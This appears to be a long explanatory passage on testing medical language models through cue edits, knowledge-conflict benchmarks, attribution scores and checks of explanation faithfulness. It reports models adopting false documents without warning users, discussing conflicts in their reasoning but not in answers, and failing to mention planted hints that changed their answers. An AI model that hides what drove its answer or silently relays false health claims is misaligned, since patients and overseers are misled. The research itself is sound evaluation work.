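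Mo and colleagues also tracked how Qwen2.5-7B's internal representation of the word "toaster" changed over the course of a trial report that used it as the name of a treatment. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the model's numerical representation of each word. The classifier labeled "toaster" as an object at first, but consistently labeled it as a treatment after about six mentions. Random sentences from medical trials with "toaster" inserted did not have this effect. The result covers only one word in one model, but it suggests that a model's representation of a word may gradually shift away from its usual meaning as the text keeps using it differently.

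Two attempts to make the models more cautious had little effect. In one, a second model inspected the text and flagged implausible claims. In the other, the model first answered from stored knowledge and then received that answer alongside the evidence. Both made "uncertain" answers slightly more common, but the two small models tested still tended to accept the evidence. The result of the second attempt is consistent with Jeripity Venkata's finding that an earlier answer makes models somewhat less likely to follow a text.

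### A medical model and a general one

Models don't always follow the text so readily. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) contains 920 pairs of web pages that disagree about a health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Scientific evidence supports one page in each pair. The pairs cover only 81 questions, and the correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of cases.

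The main comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and Meditron3-8B, a version of it with further medical training. The table shows the percentage of answers that are correct according to the scientific evidence.

| Web pages supplied | Meditron3-8B (medical) | Llama-3.1-8B (general) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| Correct page | 91.1 | 70.0 |
| Incorrect page | 60.8 | 37.8 |
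| Correct page, then incorrect page | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 79.8 | 54.4 |

The medical model improved when given a correct page and was right more often than the general model when given an incorrect one. The general model got worse even with the correct page, falling below the 73.5% it would have scored by always answering "no". It may have had trouble finding the relevant passage, since many of the pages are long (2,347 words on average). False information can't explain this drop, because the page was correct.

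Comparing answer probabilities can reveal an effect that a count of changed answers would miss. When asked without a page whether cell phones can cause cancer, both models answered "no", the medical model with a probability of 0.74 and the general model with 0.72. When given a page claiming that they can, the general model switched to "yes" with a probability of 0.87. The medical model still answered "no", but the probability of that answer fell to 0.59.

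Zhang and colleagues calculated two failure rates. When given the correct page, the medical model left 38.3% of its initially wrong answers uncorrected, and the general model left 66.5%. When given the incorrect page, they changed 31.9% and 58.7% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying too much on stored knowledge than by following a misleading page. This is true of the two rates, but the medical model had few wrong answers initially, so its uncorrected mistakes amount to about 7% of all cases, while the incorrect page turned a right answer into a wrong one in 23.5%.

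Medical training does not always make a model harder to mislead. A second medical model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, also did better than its general counterpart with correct pages (87.6% against 76.7%), but it did worse with incorrect pages (41.5% against 54.7%). Its training seems to have made it follow whatever page it received. A model's name therefore doesn't show how it will behave in a cue test, so each model has to be checked separately.

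The most important result for cue testing is that replacing the incorrect page with the correct one changed the medical model's answer in 34% of cases and the general model's in 38%. In the other cases, the models gave the same answer after reading pages with opposite conclusions, so there is little reason to expect that editing one word would change it. The results for the cancer trials probably differed for several reasons. The models tested on the trials were newer and much more capable, and the abstracts were short and stated the result plainly. Coffee and weight loss are also common subjects in health writing, whereas a single cancer trial may appear only a few times in a model's training data.

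A tester can deal with this by running the reversed text first and separately analyzing the questions on which the answer changes. If removing "not" from the text doesn't affect the model's output on those questions, the model has probably missed the word. The tester should report the number of questions left out alongside the result, because the remaining questions aren't typical and tend to be those on which the model's stored knowledge is weakest.

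### When the model should follow the text

Questions in PubMedQA and Evidence Inference are about what a study found, so the answer should come from the study even when it is surprising. Trials sometimes overturn accepted treatments, and a model that relied on its stored knowledge instead of the new trial would misreport these results, which doctors especially need to know.

Answering MedQA questions requires both the patient description and stored medical knowledge, so contradicting that knowledge in the text would make little sense. The tester can instead change facts about the patient, such as adding a penicillin allergy, so that a different option becomes correct.

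Following the supplied text becomes unsafe when the text may be false and someone will act on the answer. A person who pastes in a web page about a cancer cure usually wants to know whether the cure works, and an accurate summary of a false page could do harm. HealthContradict instructed models to answer from the supplied page but gave them credit for contradicting it when it was wrong. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have scored close to zero on the incorrect pages, so the scores are a reasonable measure of safety but don't show how well a model reads the page.

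MedCounterFact has a similar difficulty. Its questions are about what the supplied studies show, so "higher" can be an accurate answer even if the treatment is heroin. But the models rarely added a warning, which is worrying. Mo and colleagues say it is unclear where the boundary between faithfulness and safety should be.

More recent models also tend not to warn the user when a document contradicts an answer they would otherwise get right. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took questions that five models had repeatedly answered correctly and gave the models documents that contradicted those answers. The questions came from collections on health, psychology and economics, and from two general collections. In all but one of the collections, the models adopted the document's answer most of the time. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict.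 Three of the five models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

The safest wording for a cue test is "According to the abstract, was serious bleeding more common?" rather than "Does this drug cause bleeding?" Deleting "not" from the abstract changes the correct answer to the first question, but a careful model could reasonably keep its answer to the second. Testers should also let the model add a comment and score it separately. The answer "yes, according to the abstract, but this conflicts with other trials" reflects the edit, and a program that accepts only one word would discard the warning about conflicting trials, which is the part a patient most needs.

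## Editing cues and setting the expected answer

Once testers know that a model uses the evidence text, they can change a single cue and run the question again. They first have to choose how to change it and work out the correct answer to the edited question. Without that answer, they can count changed answers but can't tell which are mistakes.

### Five edits to one sentence

The belquor abstract contains the sentence "Belquor reduced the rate of atrial fibrillation by 12 percentage points." The answer to the question "According to the abstract, does belquor reduce atrial fibrillation?" is therefore "yes". The table gives five edits of "reduced", where ■ is a mask symbol, a special token that marks a gap.

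| Edit | Edited sentence | Correct answer | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Belquor the rate of atrial fibrillation by 12 percentage points. | Unclear | The sentence loses its verb and becomes shorter |
| Mask symbol | Belquor ■ the rate of atrial fibrillation by 12 percentage points. | Unclear | The text contains a symbol that may be unfamiliar to the model |
| Neutral replacement | Belquor changed the rate of atrial fibrillation by 12 percentage points. | Unclear | Very little |
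| Opposite | Belquor increased the rate of atrial fibrillation by 12 percentage points. | No | The result may be less plausible |
| Rewritten clause | Atrial fibrillation was 12 percentage points more common with belquor than with placebo. | No | Most of the words, the length and the causal verb |

Only the last two edits have a definite correct answer. After the other three, a careful reader can't tell whether the rate went up or down, so the tester should let the model answer "cannot tell" or measure only how far the probability of "yes" falls. A neutral replacement is more useful when the word is a name that doesn't affect the answer, as with the invented treatments in MedCounterFact.

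Deletion suits "not" much better than "reduced". Without "not", the abstract's other result becomes "Serious bleeding was more common with belquor than with placebo", which is grammatical and clear. Deletion also doesn't depend on a word's meaning, so a program can easily test single tokens in large datasets such as CLadder, a set of causal questions. But deletion moves every later token to a new position, and software may split the remaining text into different tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both problems by leaving the text unchanged and blocking attention to the chosen tokens. Attention is the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

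*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that replacing a word with a mask symbol removes the word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), however, this depends on how the model was trained. A model trained to fill in masked words learns to treat the mask as missing information, but most chatbots were trained to predict the next token and never learned to treat a blank or padding token that way.

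The second view has some experimental support. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, edited sentences from film reviews and measured how unexpected the results were to Gemma-2b, a small model. They counted a text as unfamiliar if it was more unexpected than 99% of the original sentences. For the version trained to follow instructions, masking words made 93% to 99% of the texts unfamiliar. Blocking attention to the words made 63% to 81% unfamiliar, deleting them 20% to 81%, and having another language model fill the gaps with fluent text only 1% to 11%. For a version trained on the review task, no method made more than about 2% of the texts unfamiliar.

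These edits replaced between 10% and 50% of each text, so masking one word in a long abstract should cause much less trouble. A fluent opposite is still safer where one exists. Rewriting the whole clause also gives fluent text, but changes so many words that the tester can't tell which ones affected the answer.

### When a changed answer is correct

Deleting "not" from the bleeding sentence is a meaning-changing edit. The correct answer goes from "no" to "yes", so the model's answer should change too. Replacing "common" with "frequent" is a meaning-preserving edit. The correct answer is still "no", and a model that changes its answer has made an error.

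| Edit | Model's answer changes | Model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-changing (delete "not") | Correct, if it changes to "yes" | Error |
| Meaning-preserving ("common" becomes "frequent") | Error | Correct |

The table assumes that the model answered the original question correctly. *MamaBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis in mothers and children, builds this condition into its measure of "diagnostic fixation". Doctors wrote pairs of cases in which a minimal change, such as a different symptom or timing, leads to a different diagnosis. A model shows fixation only if it diagnoses the first case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the second.

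Testers need both kinds of edit, because a model that ignores every edit makes no errors on the meaning-preserving ones. In an example from outside medicine, *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tested a model at three stages of training on 345 logic puzzles, using one edit to each puzzle that kept the answer and another that changed it. Accuracy rose from 79% to 87% to 97% on the first kind, but fell from 63% to 43% to 21% on the second. A tester who used only the first kind would have missed this decline. The model may have learned to ignore the edited statement, or it may have had trouble with the new puzzles for another reason.

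The direction of a meaning-changing edit also matters. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote drug-safety questions in which one fact about the patient decides whether a rule applies. One rule calls for a lower dose of tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults whose kidney function is below 30 mL/min. The patient's kidney function is 52 mL/min, so the rule doesn't apply. The medical model Lingshu-32B correctly concluded that it didn't, but still chose tramadol as its answer because of a general concern about kidney problems.

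Across 28 models, average accuracy was 57.7% when the changed fact made a warning apply and 37.1% when it made the warning unnecessary. When models got the second type of question wrong, they mentioned the changed fact 85.6% of the time, yet 69.8% of these answers kept the same choice of drug. Mentioning a cue is therefore poor evidence that the model used it. On average, the models got both questions in a pair right 20.0% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time.

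A model that tends to warn will appear to respond to the edits if every edit adds a risk. Similarly, a model that tends to answer "yes" could appear to respond to negation if every edit deletes "not". Testers should therefore add "not" to some sentences and remove it from others.

### The Causal Sensitivity Score

Multiple-choice questions have one correct answer, but a treatment plan may need several changes. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, handled this with the Causal Sensitivity Score (CSS). The study used 224 cancer cases that came with long patient records and treatment recommendations agreed by oncologists. A program made five kinds of change to the records:

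- reversing a tumor marker result, such as HER2-positive to HER2-negative
- adding an earlier treatment that had failed
- deleting mentions of tumor markers
- adding or removing past surgery
- changing the stage of the cancer (only five cases)

Turk registered the expected response to each change before running any model. If a tumor becomes HER2-negative, for example, the model should stop recommending drugs that target HER2. A second language model compared the recommendations before and after the change. It gave 1 point if the tested model had dropped all of these drugs, 0.5 if it had dropped some or only expressed doubt about them, and 0 if nothing had changed. The CSS is the average of these scores. Registering the expected responses in advance prevented Turk from choosing them to suit the results, but no independent clinician had reviewed them.

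The study also used a rubric to score how well each model's recommendations for the original cases matched the oncologists'. GPT-5.4 judged the other models' responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.4's so that GPT-5.4 would not judge itself. Turk later repeated the scoring with Claude Opus 4.7 as the only judge.

| Model | Match with oncologists | CSS, two judges | CSS, one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
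| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.359 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.341 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.314 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.391 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.428 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tie on the rubric but are 0.085 apart on the original CSS. Most of that gap arose because Claude Opus 4.7 was the stricter of the two judges. With a single judge, the gap shrinks to 0.027. GPT-5.4 and its mini version are a better example of models that score similarly on the rubric but respond differently to the changes. They are 0.027 apart on the rubric and 0.077 apart on the single-judge CSS, with the smaller model responding better. Turk also notes that the two measures rank the models in nearly opposite orders, but with only six models this could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

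The scores also varied with the kind of change, from 0.58 to 0.87 for a failed earlier treatment and from 0.04 to 0.17 for surgery. Turk calls the surgery result a blind spot shared by every model. But three medical professionals checked 100 of the results and flagged 29 of the 49 surgery edits as medically incoherent. In some, the program had added an operation meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that kept its recommendation scored 0, even if it did so because the edit was incoherent.

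Turk reports that the surgery scores stay low when the incoherent edits are left out, but this leaves only 20 results, one to five per model. Even a coherent edit can contradict the rest of the record. For example, the program could delete the entry for an operation but leave later notes that describe the patient as "post-op", and a model might reasonably rely on those notes. The surgery scores are therefore weak evidence that models ignore surgery.

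Abstracts are shorter, but an edited abstract can contradict itself in the same way if the tester changes the words that state a result without changing the numbers.

### Checking that an edit preserves the answer

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to answer questions about both original and edited patient cases. GPT-4o edited the cases in four ways: it swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the description more emotional, or made the patient sound less certain by adding hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Physicians and five models decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Each version shown to physicians was read by three of them, and no physician saw two versions of the same case.

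The researchers then repeated their analysis using only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the edit. This removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the decision. The table shows how much average accuracy changed on the remaining cases.

| Physicians or model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
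| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' answers were stable partly because the researchers had removed the cases on which the majority changed. The models' drops in accuracy are more informative. With the added hedges, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should see a clinician fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, even though the physicians' majority answer had not changed. These are older models, and newer ones may be less affected.

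Gourabathina and colleagues overstate their result when they call the remaining losses a conservative lower bound on the models' sensitivity to surface wording, because the majority answer of three physicians can stay the same by chance after an edit that changed the case. Different physicians also read the two versions, so some cases may have been removed because the readers differed, even though the edits were harmless. Still, asking clinicians for the answer is a better check than asking whether two texts look alike, since an edit can alter a detail without affecting the decision. The study reports changes in accuracy, which can hide flips when some answers become right and others become wrong, so a cue test should count the flips directly.

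*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) relied on software to preserve meaning. The study used a program called BioSyn to replace medical terms in MedMCQA questions, choosing the candidate synonym whose numerical representation was most similar to the original term's. One of its examples replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", a true synonym. Another replaces "auscultation" with "stethoscope", which confuses listening to the body with the instrument used for it.

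Alkaeed tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 questions. After the synonym edits, the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96%, and similarity scores against the reference answer fell by two to four points. Alkaeed's conclusion equates the share of valid responses with accuracy, but a valid response can be wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the synonym edits changed the chosen option. As Alkaeed acknowledges, similarity scores can also miss negation and time. This makes them a poor check for the edits that matter most in a cue test.

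A language model can check the edits instead, but a single model may be unreliable. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of general text, had two models judge edits meant to preserve the meaning. One accepted 88% to 97% of them and the other 44% to 72%. They often disagreed because the stricter model rejected synonyms. Keeping only the edits that both accept is safer, though both can still be wrong.

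A model may change its answer even when a word is replaced with a good synonym. *perturber* (2026) records school science questions that models answered correctly until someone doubled a space, made a typo or replaced a word with a similar one. Another model had judged each pair of texts equivalent. The examples show that answers can change this way, but not how often they do. A matched paraphrase, which changes about as many tokens as the cue edit but keeps the meaning, gives the tester a baseline.

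### Editing whole sentences

Sometimes a whole sentence is irrelevant to the answer. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added such sentences to MedQA questions. In one case, the correct answer is smudge cells, a kind of damaged blood cell. Adding a sentence that says the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers makes a Llama model switch its answer to teardrop cells. Editing only "teardrop" would leave the aunt and the parrot in the case, so it makes more sense to remove the whole sentence.

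A language model wrote up to eight such sentences for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that pushed that model hardest toward a wrong answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer. Nine other models lost 19 to 32 percentage points of accuracy. Ordinary irrelevant remarks would probably reduce accuracy less, since the researchers had selected the most misleading sentences.

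To find the misleading sentence, their method, also called EXCISE, blocks attention to each sentence in turn and measures how much the model's preference for its current answer weakens:

$$a_i = (z_1 - z_2) - (z_1^{(i)} - z_2^{(i)})$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the scores of the model's first and second choices with the full text, and $z_1^{(i)}$ and $z_2^{(i)}$ are the scores of the same two options with sentence $i$ blocked. Suppose teardrop cells score 3 and smudge cells 2. If blocking the parrot sentence changes the scores to 1.5 and 2.5, then $a_i = 1 - (-1) = 2$, and the answer switches to smudge cells.

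The sentence with the highest $a_i$ could also be the most important finding in the case. EXCISE therefore compares the model's internal representation of that sentence with its representation of the rest of the case, and blocks the sentence only if it fits much less well than the others. In the three models tested, this raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on the questions with misleading sentences and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the original questions. Without the comparison, accuracy on the original questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points, because the method often blocked real evidence.

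Hong and colleagues also tried switching off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry out attention, after earlier research had linked some of them to distraction. In four models, this raised average accuracy on questions with a misleading added sentence from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 32.9%, because the models had started avoiding whatever the sentence suggested. Blocking the added sentence gave 64.4% accuracy when it was misleading and 65.0% when it pointed to the correct option, close to the accuracy without any added sentence. Testing only misleading sentences would have made switching off the heads look like a partial success.

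EXCISE needs access to the model's internal workings, but a tester without that access can delete the sentence instead. On Llama-3.1-8B, the only model for which the researchers report this comparison, deletion and blocking gave almost the same accuracy. Deleting a whole sentence also leaves the others grammatical.

Sentence edits are also useful for causal claims when no single word expresses the cause. They are less suited to testing whether a model's answer depends on "not". If the tester deletes the bleeding sentence from the belquor abstract, the model may still answer "no" because nothing in the text suggests more bleeding. The same model might correctly answer "yes" if the tester deleted only "not".

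## Attribution scores and the model's own explanations

Editing cues one at a time is slow when a patient description contains dozens of them. An attribution score estimates how much one input word contributes to an answer, and a program can score a whole text without anyone deciding how to edit each word. A tester can also ask the model which words mattered. Either method can help the tester choose what to edit, but can also point to the wrong words.

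### Three ways to score three words

Suppose a doctor's note reads "Afebrile, no fever" ("afebrile" means without a fever), and the question is whether the patient has a fever. The note gives the answer twice. The table shows hypothetical probabilities that a model assigns to the correct answer, "no", after a tester masks some of the words.

| Words left in the note | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|
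| Afebrile, no fever | 0.9 |
| no fever | 0.9 |
| Afebrile, fever | 0.5 |
| Afebrile, no | 0.9 |
| Afebrile | 0.9 |
| no | 0.5 |
| fever | 0.1 |
| (none) | 0.5 |

A leave-one-out score is the drop in the answer's probability when one word is missing:

$$L_i = P(x) - P(x_{-i})$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability with the full text and $P(x_{-i})$ is the probability without word $i$. The word "no" scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. "Afebrile" scores 0, because "no fever" is enough for the model to answer correctly. Yet masking both words lowers the probability by 0.8, twice the sum of their scores. Leave-one-out can miss a cue when another part of the text repeats its information.

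Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. They handle repetition by adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each word contributes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\left[P(S_{r,i} \cup \{i\}) - P(S_{r,i})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $r$ is one of the possible orders, and $S_{r,i}$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in that order. Three words have six orders. "Afebrile" raises the probability by 0.4 in four of them and doesn't change it in the other two, so its value is 1.6 / 6 = 0.27. "No" also gets 0.27. "Fever" gets −0.13, because on its own it suggests that the patient has a fever. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 0.4, the difference between the full note and an empty one.

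Integrated gradients use slopes, which measure how fast the probability changes as an input number changes. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. The method starts from a baseline, such as a text of blank tokens, moves gradually to the real text and averages the slope along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent the real text, $x'_i$ is its baseline value, and $t$ is the fraction of the distance covered from the baseline to the real text. A word's score is the sum of the scores of all its numbers.

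To do this by hand, we can represent each word by a single number between 0 (masked) and 1 (present). The simplest formula that fits the table is $P = 0.5 + 0.4a - 0.4f + 0.8nf - 0.4anf$, where $a$, $n$ and $f$ stand for "afebrile", "no" and "fever". When all three equal $t$, the slope for "afebrile" is $0.4 - 0.4t^2$. This is 0 at the full text, where $t = 1$, but its average over the path is 0.27. With a formula of this kind, integrated gradients always equal Shapley values. In a real model, the probability can curve in other ways between the baseline and the full text, and the two methods often disagree.

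| Method | Access needed | Model runs for a text of *n* words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Answer probabilities | *n* + 1 |
| Exact Shapley values | Answer probabilities | 2 to the power *n* |
| Approximate Shapley values | Answer probabilities | Often dozens or hundreds |
| Integrated gradients | The model's weights | A fixed number, such as 30, each with a slope calculation |
| The model's own explanation | Text output | 1 |

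Exact Shapley values for a 20-word sentence would take more than a million runs, so programs estimate them, for example by scoring groups of neighboring words first. If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, the tester has to run each version of the sentence many times and count the answers. The tester can't compute integrated gradients for such a model.

### Adding up scores by cue category

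A program first adds the scores of the tokens in each word, so "belquor" gets one score even though it is split into several tokens. It then adds the scores of all words with the same tag. In the doctor's note, negation gets a total of 0.27 if the tester tags only "no". A list of negation words would probably miss "afebrile" because its negation is in a prefix. Tagging that word too would raise the total to 0.53.

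Positive and negative scores cancel out in a sum. If "not" scores 0.3 in one text and −0.3 in another, the total is 0 even though the word affected both answers. Adding absolute values avoids this but hides the direction of the effect. A category with many words will tend to have a large total, so testers also need the average per word. Leave-one-out scores don't add up reliably, as the doctor's note shows, so it is better to mask the whole category at once.

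The word lists have to suit the question. *TAME* (2026), a study of harmful behavior that spreads after a model is trained on a narrow task, groups "no", "not" and "never" with words of reassurance such as "safe" and "trust". That may work for its subject, but a total for this group would be a poor measure of reliance on negation.

### Testing the scores by masking words

If a set of scores is right, masking the top-ranked words should quickly lower the answer's probability. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

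$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[P(x) - P(x^{(i)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the text with the top $i$ words masked, and $K$ is the number of steps. In the doctor's note, masking "no" and then "afebrile" gives drops of 0.4 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 0.6. If the ranking puts "fever" second instead, the drops are 0.4 and 0, and the AOPC is 0.2. AOPC depends on the attribution scores only through the order in which they rank the words, so doubling every score would not change it.

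Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, used AOPC to compare explanations of BioLinkBERT, a small biomedical model. They had trained it to judge whether a study's methods were rigorous, which is literature classification, not question answering. Their sample of 200 studies (80,901 tokens) was spread evenly across the model's predicted probabilities, so it included many hard cases. They adapted AOPC to mask words that counted for rigor separately from words that counted against it, since masking the latter should raise the predicted probability of rigor.

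| Source of the scores | AOPC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.222 | 0.200 to 0.244 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.202 to 0.247 |
| GPT-4o, without seeing the tokens | 0.025 | 0.012 to 0.038 |
| GPT-4o, seeing the tokens | 0.029 | 0.014 to 0.043 |

GPT-4o was explaining another model, BioLinkBERT. It chose which tokens to mask, received the resulting probabilities and gave every token a score. It ran more masking tests than SHAP, which needed only 86 for a 512-token text, but it still scored "pilot" as a sign of rigor, while SHAP and integrated gradients scored it as the opposite. A current model might do better, but a program that calculates the scores directly is also cheaper than GPT-4o, which cost about a dollar per study.

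SHAP and integrated gradients had almost the same AOPC, but the correlation between their token scores was only 0.367, so one set of scores accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from the baseline for integrated gradients, a text of padding tokens to which BioLinkBERT assigned an 11.7% probability of being rigorous. Zhou and colleagues point out that starting from such a low probability may inflate the scores of words that push the prediction toward rigor. If negation ranks high by one method and low by the other, AOPC can't show which is right for that category, so the tester has to edit the words to find out.

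Masking is also a fairer test for a fill-in-the-blank model like BioLinkBERT than for most chatbots.

### Metrics that reward keeping more words

Some tests of attribution scores keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. One such metric, Soft-NS, gives a high mark if the model's output changes little when the high-scoring words stay. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can get a higher mark just by giving every word a high score, because more of the text is kept. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got a mark of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept about 18 and got 0.089.

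Their solution is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same share of words on average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share to keep. With this correction, random scores ranked last on average in both models tested. But on the companion metric, which removes the high-scoring words, random scores did better than two or three of the eight real methods in each model. All five datasets were general-domain, and medical text could give different results. Testers should include random scores in any comparison and mask the same number of words for every method. In the adapted AOPC, the number of masked tokens differs between methods, because each method masks as many tokens as it has labeled positive or negative.

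In one of Huang and Chan's examples, a negative film review contains the phrase "very little positive". Their method marked the whole phrase, while the other methods tended to mark "positive" or a word near it. This is only one review, but it shows that a method can give a low score to the words that reverse a meaning and a high score to the word they reverse.

### Scores that support a wrong answer

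Even an accurate score describes only the model's behavior, which may be mistaken. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced drug and disease names in the wrong options of exam questions. One question described a 73-year-old man with chest pain on exertion, and the older model Flan-T5-large correctly chose metoprolol (a heart drug) with a statin. When the researchers replaced "metoprolol" in a different option with "N-acetylglucosamine", the model switched to a third option, which was wrong. The Shapley values also shifted to support the wrong answer, although the patient description had not changed.

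Xian and colleagues call such explanations deceptive. The explanations could mislead a doctor who took them as medical reasons, but attribution scores are supposed to follow the model's answer. The study gives examples of the shift but doesn't report how often it happened. The researchers also found that the highest-scoring token was closely tied to the chosen option, which they connect with how models link answers to option letters. A cue test should therefore leave the answer options out of its category totals.

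### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Asking a model to explain its answer takes one call and no access to its weights. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is little reason to trust the explanation, because the model generates it in the same way as the answer, with no information about how it reached that answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets the standard that an explanation should mention every factor that influenced the answer and no others.

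Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured both failures on 30 MedQA questions. GPT-4o listed the pieces of information in each patient description, which the researchers call concepts, and rewrote the question without each one in turn. They then collected 50 responses to every version and calculated how far the answers had shifted:

$$D = \sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

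Here $P(y)$ and $P'(y)$ are the probabilities of option $y$ before and after the edit. An edit that changes the split between two options from 80/20 to 50/50 has an effect of 0.22, and one that leaves the split unchanged has an effect of 0. The researchers compared these effects with how often the model's explanations gave each concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores close to 1 if it mainly mentions the concepts that affect its answers.

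GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals overlap widely (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the scores are weak evidence for ranking the models. GPT-4o also wrote the edits and judged every model's explanations, including its own.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food because she thinks she is fat. The model had to choose a long-term treatment. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

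| Information in the question | Measured effect | Explanations that give it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental status ("alert and oriented") had the largest effect of any concept, but Claude never mentioned it. A tester who edited only the information Claude mentioned would have missed this effect.

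### Removing the reasons a model gives

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasons and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]". The answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

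They conclude that many of the reasons didn't affect the answer, but an unchanged answer is weak evidence of this. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may have no more effect than removing "afebrile" from the doctor's note.

According to the study, removing the quoted words helped the models more often than it harmed them, but this contradicts its accuracy figures, which fell by one to five percentage points on average. The claim compares two rates with different denominators. ChatGPT got 92 questions right and eight wrong, so its rate of corrected answers is calculated from eight questions and its rate of spoiled answers from 92.

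The experiment with hints is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answers. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the main clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions. Removing a named concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 19.2% for symptoms and 31.8% for anatomy, and the researchers advise particular caution with explanations based on symptoms.

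The study's worked example casts doubt on the measure. GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as reasons, and the researchers count both as having caused the answer. Neither term appears in the question as the paper presents it, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Unstable answers also affect the figures. In three of the six models, a simple paraphrase changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did (for OpenBioLLM-8B, 51% against 28%). This instability may also explain why removing concepts changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, since a model with low confidence in an answer is more likely both to be wrong and to change it.

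### Edits that models propose themselves

A tester can ask the model what edit to the text would change its answer, rather than asking for its reasons. The tester can then check this prediction by running the edited text in a new conversation.

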